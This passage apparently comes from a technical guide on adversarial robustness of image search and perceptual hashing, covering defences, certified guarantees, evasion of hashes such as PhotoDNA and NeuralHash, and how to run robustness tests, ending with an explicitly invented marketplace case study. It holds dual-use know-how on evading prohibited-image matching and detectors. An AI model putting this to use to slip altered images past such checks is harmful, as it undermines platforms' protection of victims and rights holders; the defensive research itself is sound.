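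The blur result is less reassuring than it looks, because that attack was not designed specifically to withstand blurring. In Xiao and colleagues' test, the attackers did prepare for blurring, and the blur check missed more than 96% of their pictures. Cleaning by blur might fail less completely, because those attackers had a much larger budget and flagging a picture is a different task from restoring its matches. Zhou and Patel (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning*, note that many defences that preprocess or randomise the input still fail against attackers who adapt to them. Cleaning takes little computation, so it is still worth using, but not as the main defence.

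### Watching for runs of near-identical queries

An attacker who learns from a search engine's results has to submit many versions of one picture. QAIR typically needed a few dozen. Ordinary users rarely submit that many nearly identical versions of a photograph.

An operator can therefore store a fingerprint of each recent query from an account and count how many nearly match. The fingerprint should come from a copy-detection hash such as PDQHash rather than the search model's own descriptor, which the attack is designed to change. An alarm after ten near-identical queries would interrupt a typical QAIR run in its first third. The operator can also hide similarity scores from users.

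These query counts show that such attacks leave a trail, but not how often innocent users would trigger false alarms, for example by repeatedly cropping the same photograph. An attacker could also spread the queries over many accounts. Monitoring cannot detect transfer attacks, which require no queries. It also reduces users' privacy, since the operator must keep fingerprints of what people search for.

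### Why training against the strongest attack can fail

Adversarial training changes the model itself. In the standard method for classifiers, developed by Mądry and colleagues, each training step alters the pictures with the strongest attack available, then adjusts the model to handle the altered versions. When used for retrieval, the same method can make the model give every picture the same descriptor.

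Many retrieval models learn from triplets. Each triplet consists of an anchor picture, a positive that shows the same thing and a negative that shows something else. The training loss is

max(0, d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative) + γ),

where d is the distance between descriptors and γ is a safety margin, 0.2 in Zhou and Patel's experiments. They call the difference between the two distances the hardness of the triplet. For descriptors of length 1, it ranges from −2 to 2.

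Suppose the positive is 0.5 from the anchor and the negative is 0.9. The hardness is −0.4 and the loss is 0. A strong attack then alters the pictures until the distances are 1.2 and 0.3, which raises the hardness to 0.9 and the loss to 1.1. If the model gave every picture the same descriptor, both distances would be 0 and the loss would be 0.2 under any attack. When attacks keep the loss far above 0.2, training can reduce it most easily by pulling all the descriptors together, which produces a model that resists every attack but can't retrieve the right pictures.

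One of Zhou and Patel's training runs ended this way. Even an attack designed to move descriptors as far as possible moved them by 0.000, and Recall@1 on photographs of birds was 0.8%. Yet the model scored 29.7 on a combined measure of robustness to several attacks, against 3.8 for an undefended model and 33.5 for Zhou and Patel's full method. Without the ordinary accuracy beside the robustness score, a reader could mistake a useless model for a well-defended one.

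### Training against weaker attacks

Researchers have limited the attack used to train ranking models. *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (2020) reports that the training loss diverged with the standard method, possibly because the altered pictures were too hard. It instead moves each picture's descriptor as far as possible from its original position, ignoring which pictures are positive or negative, and trains the model on the result. Every attack on retrieval has to move a descriptor, so a model whose descriptors move less should be more resistant to all of them.

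*Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (2021) trains the model to separate the positive and the negative after an attack has pulled them together. Once the two have the same descriptor, they are equally far from the anchor and the loss equals γ. The attack then stops, so the loss does not exceed that of a collapsed model.

Zhou and Patel instead choose a target hardness in advance. The attack raises the triplet's hardness to the target and goes no further. The target follows the model's progress:

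target hardness = −γ × ℓ,

where ℓ is the loss in the previous round divided by 0.2, with a maximum of 1. While the loss is 0.2 or more, the target stays at −0.2, which makes the attack weak. When the loss has fallen to 0.05, the target rises to −0.05. The model therefore meets harder pictures only after it has learned to place ordinary ones. A further term in the loss keeps an altered anchor closer to its own original than the positive is.

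The table compares the three methods on a ResNet-18 with a budget of 8/255. Each cell shows Recall@1 for unaltered queries, then Recall@1 under an attack that moves the query's descriptor as far as possible, essentially as PIRE does.

| Training method | Birds (CUB-200) | Cars (Cars-196) | Products (Stanford Online Products) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 53.9 → 0.0 | 62.5 → 0.0 | 62.9 → 0.0 |
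| Moving descriptors (2020) | 37.1 → 3.9 | 57.1 → 0.7 | 52.7 → 3.8 |
| Pulling pairs together (2021) | 30.6 → 13.6 | 46.8 → 18.4 | 45.3 → 15.4 |
| Rising hardness (2022) | 37.2 → 17.1 | 61.7 → 31.2 | 48.3 → 38.6 |

The newest of the three is the best on every collection, but the accuracy it loses on ordinary queries varies widely. On cars, its ordinary Recall@1 drops by less than one point, and it keeps half of the remaining score under attack. On birds, the drop is almost 17 points, and an attack still removes more than half of what remains. A shop that adopted it for product search would find the right item first for 48% of ordinary queries instead of 63%, in return for protection against attacks that may be rare.

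Zhou and Patel acknowledge that much of their method's ordinary accuracy comes from how they select the training triplets, though the 2021 method was less robust even with the same selection. Each training step also takes about nine passes through the network. Stronger attacks during training do not necessarily help. When the attack used 32 rounds instead of 8, the 2020 method's ordinary Recall@1 on birds fell to 8.5%.

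### Training a hash-based system

Standard adversarial training works poorly for hash codes too. When Xiao and colleagues tried a fast version on CIFAR-10, the best of their four models scored an mAP of 76.9 on ordinary queries, compared with 85.4 for the undefended model. Its mAP fell to 32.8 under an attack with 8 rounds and to 13.0 under one with 100. Testing with only 8 rounds would have made the defence look more than twice as good as it was. This result led the team to work on detection instead.

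Wang, Lin and Li (2022), in *CgAT*, gave the training a better target. For each training picture they compute a centre code by a vote on each bit. Pictures that show the same thing vote for their own value, and unrelated pictures vote against theirs. The anchor code used for planted images counts only votes of the first kind. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the centre codes from the model's current hash codes.
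2. Alter each picture with seven rounds of projected gradient descent, moving its code as far as possible from its centre.
3. Adjust the model to bring the altered picture's code back towards the centre, while keeping the ordinary training loss in the sum so that unrelated pictures stay apart.

The next table gives the mAP over the first 5,000 results with 32-bit codes. The last two columns show results under Wang and colleagues' own attack, the strongest they tested, with 100 rounds and a budget of 8/255.

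| Collection | Ordinary, undefended | Ordinary, defended | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr-25K | 84.0 | 77.1 | 17.0 | 37.9 |
| NUS-WIDE | 82.2 | 72.1 | 9.9 | 54.4 |
| MS-COCO | 60.5 | 54.1 | 8.9 | 34.2 |

The defended model scores 6 to 10 points lower than the undefended one on ordinary queries, but 21 to 44 points higher under attack. An earlier defence for hashing lost slightly more on ordinary NUS-WIDE queries and scored only 30.8 under the same attack. The results again depend on which attack is used for testing. The defended NUS-WIDE model scored 64.6 against an older attack, ten points higher than against the strongest one.

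Newer research applies less directly. *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning* (2025) trains a varied group of models together and finds that defences adapted from classifiers work poorly for distance-based models. But it tests how well the models cluster images, not how well they rank search results. The most relevant evidence for the encoders companies now use comes from a CLIP model that Croce and colleagues hardened in 2025. It kept far more of its retrieval accuracy under attack than ordinary CLIP.

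### A guarantee for the first result

A model that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one. Certified robustness rules this out for changes below a certain size by proving that they cannot alter the outcome. *RetrievalGuard* (Wu, Zhang and Huang, 2022) provides such a proof for the first search result.

The proof starts with the query's margin, which is its distance to the nearest wrong picture minus its distance to the nearest right one. If the margin is 0.4 and an attack moves the query's descriptor by less than 0.2, the nearest right picture gets less than 0.2 farther away and any wrong one gets less than 0.2 closer. The first result is therefore still a right picture, although it may not be the same one as before.

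An ordinary network sets no useful limit on how far a small change in the pixels can move the descriptor. RetrievalGuard creates one by adding random noise to many copies of the picture and averaging their descriptors. Two pictures that differ only slightly produce almost the same range of noisy copies, so their averages can't be far apart. For descriptors of length 1, the guarantee covers any change smaller than

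r = 2σ · Φ⁻¹(½ + margin/8).

Here σ is the strength of the noise when colour values run from 0 to 1, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The size of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared differences in colour values.

With a margin of 0.4 and σ = 1, the strongest noise tested, r is 2 × Φ⁻¹(0.55) = 0.25. Spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a 224 × 224 picture, this is a sixth of one brightness level per value. The largest possible margin, 2, would give r = 1.35, or 0.9 levels per value. Even then, the guarantee would not cover changing every value by one level, and Belousov and colleagues' attack on DINOv2 changed values by up to three levels. The smoothed model may resist larger changes in practice, but the proof does not guarantee this.

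The average also has to be accurate. Wu and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture and subtracted the possible sampling error from the margin. By their formula, this subtracts 0.068, compared with 0.215 for 10,000 copies. Of the queries that found the right kind of picture, about 4% had no margin left to certify with 100,000 copies, and 14% had none with 10,000.

RetrievalGuard is a sound proof of concept, but it is too slow and too limited to protect a working search engine. Processing one picture took about three minutes on a data-centre graphics card. The indexed pictures also need averaged descriptors, so processing a million of them would take one such card nearly six years. More noise extends the guarantee for some queries but lowers ordinary accuracy. Training the model on noisy pictures helped at every noise level but did not remove this trade-off.

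### Strengthening an existing copy-finding hash

Copy detection is easier, because the system only has to decide whether an upload is a version of a known picture. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes DualShield, which protects existing perceptual hashes without retraining them.

Before an owner publishes a picture, DualShield computes a perturbation that makes later copies match more reliably, using the same kind of gradient loop as an attack, with a budget of 16/255. When someone uploads a picture, DualShield adds random noise to both the upload and the stored reference, compares them, and repeats this with fresh noise. It decides whether they match by the majority answer from 100 comparisons, then runs another 5,000 to measure how strongly they support that answer.

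Sun and colleagues tested eight hashes against attackers with full knowledge of the system. The table shows the average share of uploads that were not matched.

| Typical change per colour value, in levels out of 255 | No defence | Voting only | Voting and altered reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 95.9% | 25.5% | 0.1% |
| 26 | 99.9% | 45.1% | 4.6% |
| 52 | 100% | 60.8% | 30.8% |

Averaged over the three levels, the success rate fell from 98.6% to 11.8%. For attackers without access to the model, it fell from 20.6% to 1.3%. Attacks at 52 levels badly damage the pictures, so most of the remaining successes come with a loss of picture quality.

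One of the eight hashes, C-PDQ, matched every pair of unrelated pictures in this set-up, with or without DualShield. It would therefore be useless as a detector, even though no attack on it could succeed once the defence was on. Leaving it out raises the average attack success rate from 11.8% to about 13.5%.

The guarantee covers only changes much smaller than those made by the attacks in the table. DualShield certifies that no change with a Euclidean length below about 0.3 can prevent a match. A change of that length, spread evenly over one of these 512 × 512 pictures, alters each colour value by less than a tenth of a brightness level. An attacker could instead change about 5,800 of the 786,432 colour values by one level each and stay within the guarantee.

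For seven of the eight hashes, the average certified length was exactly 0.2993. The certified length is σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where σ is the noise level, 0.1, and p is the proven minimum share of noisy comparisons that give the same answer. If all 5,000 comparisons agree, p is 0.9986 and the length is 0.2993, the maximum for this noise level and number of comparisons. Because all seven hashes reached that maximum, the test can't show which of them is the most robust.

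The defence has other costs:

- Each upload needs thousands of hash computations instead of one.
- The altered references do not always look like the originals. Average structural similarity ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the hash, and Sun and colleagues report visible changes in texture for two of them.
- Some hashes became worse at recognising ordinary edits. SSCD, a descriptor made for copy detection, missed 2% of pictures cropped to 90% of their width and height before the change and 79% after it.

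DualShield suits a photo agency or news organisation that controls what it publishes and wants to find copies later. It is less suited to material already in circulation, because nobody can alter the copies people have. Voting alone could still be used on that material, but it let through 43.8% of attacks on average.

### Matching uploads against prohibited images

Platforms that check uploads against lists of prohibited images keep their systems private, so an attacker usually has to work without access to the model. In *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024), Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues tested three widely used hashes under these conditions: Microsoft's PhotoDNA, Meta's PDQ and Apple's NeuralHash. They limited the visible damage to the picture and the number of queries, which earlier studies had allowed to run into the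 millions.

They conclude that the hashes are considerably more robust than earlier studies suggested. Their results fully support this for forced matches, where someone tries to make a harmless picture match a chosen one. Every such attempt failed on all three hashes, which makes it less likely that someone could be sent a harmless picture designed to set off an alarm. The evidence is mixed for missed matches. PDQ withstood each attack tested in at least 99% of cases and NeuralHash in at least 72%, but PhotoDNA did not withstand them reliably.

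Madden and colleagues then added a simple defence that flips a random tenth of the hash bits each time a picture is hashed. This makes the output harder to learn from, because the same picture no longer always gives the same hash. With this defence, the highest success rate against any of the three hashes was 27%. The tests used 100 pictures, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

The 2026 tests reached 100% against an undefended NeuralHash, but those attackers had full knowledge of the model. The difference shows how much a platform depends on keeping its model private and limiting how often outsiders can test a picture against it. Madden and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 queries per picture. An attacker learns far less from a platform that never tells uploaders the hash and that notices repeated near-copies.

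### When the defence exposes private photographs

A pirate who alters a stolen picture and a woman who alters a photograph of her street use the same computation, so a defence that restores matches for one picture can restore them for the other. Xiao and colleagues developed stashing and later listed it among the attacks on image retrieval in the paper that introduced their detector.

People who lose this protection may not find out. If a platform rejects an altered upload, the owner knows something is wrong. But if the platform cleans the picture before indexing it, or switches to a hardened model and recomputes its descriptors, the picture starts to appear in search results. A face search company can do the same with altered portraits, which is one reason altering a portrait offers only temporary protection.

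Hardening can also make a leaked index more revealing. Croce and colleagues' method could reconstruct pictures from a hardened CLIP's descriptors but not from ordinary CLIP's. An operator who adopts a hardened model should protect the stored descriptors as carefully as the pictures.

Against some threats, the operator can choose a defence that leaves private photographs alone. A marketplace that worries only about planted images can scan for hubs, which are images that appear in too many searches. This scan exposes no one, because stashed photographs appear in too few searches. The quantisation check is less selective, since it also caught most untargeted attacks.

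Copyright and prohibited-image checks can't separate defences by type of attack, because people evading these checks want a picture to go unfound, just as people protecting private photographs do. The operator can instead harden only the matcher that compares uploads with a fixed list, and keep the ordinary model for general search. The hardened matcher will not find a private photograph that isn't on the list. If the operator does harden the general search, a setting that keeps a user's pictures out of the index would protect them better than the perturbations that the hardened model defeats.

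## Running and reporting a robustness test

In a robustness test, the tester looks for the worst result an attacker could achieve, which ordinary testing rarely finds. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the example of a system that fails once in a billion inputs. A million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but an attacker looks for it on purpose, so the tester has to do the same. If the tester's attack fails, the system may be robust or the tester may not have tried hard enough, so the report has to describe what the tester tried as well as the result.

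### The order of the tests

1. Pick one case from the threat table and decide what counts as success before running anything.
2. Fix what the attacker knows, how much a picture may change and how many searches the attacker may run. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that attackers know how the defence works. They accept a secret only if the operator can easily replace it and attackers cannot work it out by querying the system. Fresh random noise for each query meets both conditions. A private encoder fails the first, because replacing it means recomputing every descriptor in the index.
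3. Measure ordinary accuracy with the defence on and off. If the defence rejects suspicious pictures, count how many ordinary ones it rejects at several settings.
4. Run a noise control, as Liu and colleagues did for PIRE. With a limit of ε per colour value, moving every value up or down by the full ε at random gives the largest noise the budget allows.
5. Run the strongest attack that suits the case, at several budgets.
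6. Repeat the test after the resizing and compression that the real system applies. Try the attack both as it is and prepared for this processing, and process some unaltered pictures for comparison.
7. Repeat the test against an attacker who knows the defence and tries to get around it.

Carlini and colleagues warn against following their own, much longer checklist mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every item and some of the strongest defences of the time did not.

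Testers should measure visible damage with more than one image-quality score, because scores can disagree about adversarial images and an attacker can optimise against any one of them. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine measures for this reason. A tester who uses structural similarity to match the noise to the attack should check the match with a second score.

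### A measure for each case

| Case | Main measure | Report as well |
|---|---|---|
| Failed query | Loss of mAP or Recall@K | Recall at several values of K |
| Unfindable private image | Expected number of searches needed to find it | Share of private images that no probe finds |
| Concealed query | Overlap with the hidden picture's results | Rank of an exact copy of the hidden picture |
| Planted image | Share of ordinary searches that return it | The same share for unrelated searches |

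Li and colleagues give results for failed queries at ranks 1, 5 and 10. An attack that only moves the right picture to second or third place has done little harm. For private images, the tester should repeat the calculation at looser retrieval thresholds, because the platform chooses the threshold and can change it.

For a concealed query, the overlap is the number of its first K results that are also among the hidden picture's first K results, divided by K. If K is 20 and the two lists share 14 pictures, the overlap is 70%. The tester should subtract the unaltered carrier's overlap from this figure. A concealed query can return many photographs of the right tower and still miss the one copy the user wants, so the tester should also put an exact copy of the hidden picture in the test index and record its rank.

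For planted images, the tester needs one set of searches to compute the alteration and a different set to measure its effect. Recall is a poor measure of that effect because the right product usually stays on the results page.

### How the same results give different scores

Suppose an ordinary search puts a correct image first for 60 of 100 queries. After the attack, 15 of those 60 still work, and the other 40 still fail. Recall@1 has fallen by 45 points. The success rate is 75% if the tester counts only the 60 searches that worked before the attack, as *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) does. It is 85% if the tester counts every altered query with a wrong first result. All three figures are correct, so the tester has to state which one they are reporting.

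Two measures can also rank the same attacks in opposite orders. *QAIR* compares its method with OptAttack, an older attack allowed up to 10,000 queries per picture. On the bird photographs, OptAttack lowered Recall@1 to 0.08 and QAIR lowered it to 0.16, but OptAttack's success rate was 4% and QAIR's was 69%. OptAttack usually changed the pictures more than the budget allowed, which counted as a failure in the success rate but not in Recall@1. A tester should count pictures over the budget as failed attempts in every score.

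QAIR's success criterion has a different weakness. An attack can replace the whole top-K list and leave Recall@K perfect because every new picture is still relevant, as in the bird photograph example. In QAIR's own tests, the success rate rose roughly as Recall@K fell, so the criterion is a reasonable substitute for Recall@K when the index is unlabelled. On a large index with thousands of similar pictures, the tester should also check a random sample of the new lists and count how many still show the right thing.

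### Is the model strong or the attack weak?

An attack can fail because of a programming error, too few rounds or a gradient that points in an unhelpful direction. Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks that reveal such problems:

- An attack with many rounds should do at least as well as one with a single step.
- Doubling the number of rounds should not raise the success rate. At a budget of 8/255, attacks with full knowledge of a classifier usually settle within 100 to 1,000 rounds.
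- A larger budget should raise the success rate until it reaches 100%. With no limit, the attacker can simply replace the picture.
- An attack on the exact model should beat a transfer attack. If it doesn't, the defence is probably hiding the gradient without making the model more robust.

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) examines Sabre, a published defence for classifiers that had failed the first check. In the original evaluation, the model scored higher against 100 rounds of projected gradient descent than against a single step. Fixing one line of code broke the defence.

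Attackers can use whichever method works on a given picture. If one attack succeeds on 60 of 100 pictures and a second on 50, the two together may succeed on 80, and the success rate to report is then 80%.

### The Pharos-guided attack

Older untargeted attacks on hash codes use only part of the available information. HAG moves a picture's code away from the original code, and SDHA moves it away from the codes of relevant pictures, but neither moves it towards the codes of irrelevant ones. *Reliable and Efficient Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Deep Hashing-Based Retrieval* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Pharos-guided attack, designed to move the code away from those of relevant pictures and towards those of irrelevant ones, so that testers would have a strong and fast standard attack.

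The attack first computes a pharos code by a vote on each bit, like the centre codes in CgAT, the training method from the previous section:

b* = sign( Σᵢ Σⱼ (wᵢ bᵢ − wⱼ bⱼ) ),

where bᵢ are the codes of relevant pictures, bⱼ those of irrelevant ones, and the weights w depend on how many labels each picture shares with the query. With equal weights, each bit of b* is +1 if relevant pictures have a higher average at that position than irrelevant ones, and −1 if they have a lower one.

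Suppose that at one position the relevant pictures average +0.2 and the irrelevant ones +0.6. The pharos code is −1 there, so the attack pushes the code towards +1. If the original picture had +1, HAG would push the code towards −1, which differs from slightly more than half of the relevant pictures but also from most of the irrelevant ones that the attacker wants in the results.

The attack then uses projected gradient descent to move the altered picture's code as far as possible from b*, concentrating on bits that have not yet clearly flipped. Wang and colleagues used 100 rounds, a step of 1/255 and a budget of 8/255. The table shows the mAP on NUS-WIDE with 32-bit codes after each attack. DPH and DCH are hashing methods, and the defended models went through an early form of adversarial training.

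| Attack | DPH, undefended | DPH, defended | DCH, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 65.9 | 70.5 |
| ProS-GAN | 34.6 | 67.2 | 58.2 |
| HAG | 14.3 | 47.5 | 29.5 |
| SDHA | 15.4 | 47.2 | 46.3 |
| Pharos-guided | 11.5 | 42.2 | 21.7 |

The choice of attack matters much more on the defended models than on the undefended one, where all the attacks give similar results except ProS-GAN, a targeted attack that was not built for this purpose. Testing DCH with only SDHA would have made the defence look more than twice as good as it did under the Pharos-guided attack, and testing DPH with only ProS-GAN would have made the defence look perfect.

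The attack took 0.04 seconds per picture, compared with 0.59 for HAG, which ran for 2,000 rounds. The attack's results levelled off after about 20 rounds on the undefended model but only after about 50 on the defended one. Enough rounds to test an undefended model may therefore be too few for a defended one.

The Pharos-guided attack is suitable only for testing failed queries in hash-based systems. It requires the exact model and labelled pictures, which an operator usually has. CgAT also trains a model against a similar attack, and Carlini and colleagues warn that testing with the attack used in training tends to overstate robustness. When Wang and colleagues trained a model against their own attack, that attack was still the most damaging one they tried, leaving an mAP of 37.7 compared with 45.3 for SDHA. Testers should nevertheless add an attack of a different kind.

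### Attacking the defence itself

A standard attack is not adapted to the defence it is used against. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examines thirteen defences by looking for the likely weak point of each and building an attack around it.

One common method is to add each obstacle to the score that the attack minimises. Xiao and colleagues did this to try to pass all three checks of their detector at once. Their attack minimised

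D(x′, target) − λ₁ · Q(x′) + λ₂ · D(x′, blurred x′),

where D is the distance between two codes or network outputs and Q is the quantisation loss. The first term brings the picture close to ordinary ones, the second raises the suspiciously low quantisation loss, and the third makes the picture withstand blurring. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ decide which check the attack works hardest to pass. Xiao and colleagues tried a range of values, and a tester should report the best result for the attacker, including both how often the picture met its goal and how often it escaped detection.

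If a defence adds random noise, the attack should average its gradient over many draws of that noise. The tester should also fix the noise at one value and confirm that the attack then succeeds. Rounding and JPEG compression give no useful gradient, so the attack can apply them when it computes the score and ignore them when it computes the gradient.

### How many pictures are enough?

If an attack succeeds on 45 of 50 pictures, the success rate is 90%, but another 50 pictures could easily give a different figure. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for the true rate:

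( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ),

where p is the observed rate, n the number of pictures and z = 1.96. Here p = 0.9 and n = 50, so the interval is (0.938 ± 0.092) / 1.077, or 79% to 96%. With 450 successes in 500 it would be 87% to 92%. Even if an attack never succeeds in 50 attempts, the upper end of the interval is 7%.

QAIR's success rate of 69% on birds comes from 100 pictures, so its confidence interval is 59% to 77%. The differences between its best surrogate models, which scored from 69% to 73%, may be due to chance.

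The formula assumes that the pictures are independent. The 55 Oxford queries that Liu and colleagues used show only 11 landmarks, so they contain less information than 55 unrelated pictures would. The tester can instead draw 11 landmarks at random, allowing repeats, and recompute the mAP from the queries for those landmarks. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores gives an approximate 95% confidence interval.

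### A worked assessment

Fennick is an invented marketplace for furniture and lamps, and every figure in this example is also invented. Shoppers search its 2 million listings by photograph and see the first 20 results. Its encoder is a lightly fine-tuned version of a public one.

Anyone can upload a listing, so Fennick's search team tests for planted images. Its threat model assumes a seller who knows the public encoder and alters photographs of rugs and mirrors so that they appear in searches for lamps. The seller may change each colour value by up to 8/255 and makes no test searches. The team also tests against an attacker who has obtained Fennick's exact model.

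The team picks 50 listing photographs at random and alters them to move their descriptors towards the average descriptor of 1,000 public lamp photographs. It adds the altered photographs to a copy of the index and runs 2,000 real lamp searches not used in the attack. An altered photograph succeeds if it appears in the first 20 results for at least 1% of these searches. The main measure is the share of searches that return at least one altered photograph.

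Before the attack, 86% of the searches return the right kind of lamp. None of the 50 pictures succeeds unaltered or with only random noise added. On the exact model, 28 succeed after 20 rounds of the attack, 45 after 200 and still 45 after 400, so the team uses 200 rounds.

Fennick shrinks uploads to 1,000 pixels and saves them as JPEGs. As a defence, it scans for hubs, then staff review the 60 most suspicious listings and remove the planted ones. Each cell in the table below gives the number of successful pictures and the share of lamp searches affected.

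| Test (all figures invented) | Seller with the public encoder | Attacker with the exact model |
|---|---|---|
| Original file | 17 of 50, 11% | 45 of 50, 42% |
| After Fennick's processing | 3 of 50, 2% | 14 of 50, 8% |
| Attack prepared for the processing | 13 of 50, 8% | 40 of 50, 33% |
| Prepared, with the scan, attacker unaware of it | 4 of 50, 3% | 6 of 50, 4% |
| Prepared, with the scan, attacker aware of it | 5 of 50, 6% | 16 of 50, 21% |

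Stopping after the second row would have made the processing look like a good defence, and stopping after the fourth would have made the scan look like one. An attacker who knows about the scan aims each picture at a different type of lamp, so that none appears often enough to stand out. Only 16 pictures then succeed on the exact model, but they affect many searches because they rarely appear in the same search.

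Measuring recall would not have revealed the problem. With 42% of searches affected, 85% still return the right kind of lamp, down from 86%.

The team's report reads:

> **Planted images in Fennick's lamp search (invented example).** On behalf of shoppers and lamp sellers, we tested whether a seller could make unrelated products appear in lamp searches by altering their photographs. We used encoder version 7. With our upload processing and hub scan in place, a seller who knows the public encoder and the scan succeeded with 5 of 50 pictures (95% interval 4% to 21%). These pictures affected 6% of 2,000 lamp searches. An attacker with our exact model succeeded with 16 of 50 (21% to 46%) and affected 21% of searches. Unaltered pictures and pictures with random noise never succeeded. The attack changed colour values by at most 8/255 and ran for 200 rounds with a step of 1/255. Doubling the rounds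 did not improve it. We have published the code, and we keep the pictures and search list for repeat tests. The scan is not sufficient protection if our model leaks. We will scan each type of lamp separately and repeat the test. We did not test other product categories, text searches, larger changes, pictures redrawn with an image generator, altered pictures in our training data, failed queries, concealed queries or the privacy of customers' photographs. We also did not test sellers who plant more than 50 pictures, choose pictures that already resemble lamps, or use our search results to improve their pictures. These results do not apply to later versions of the encoder.
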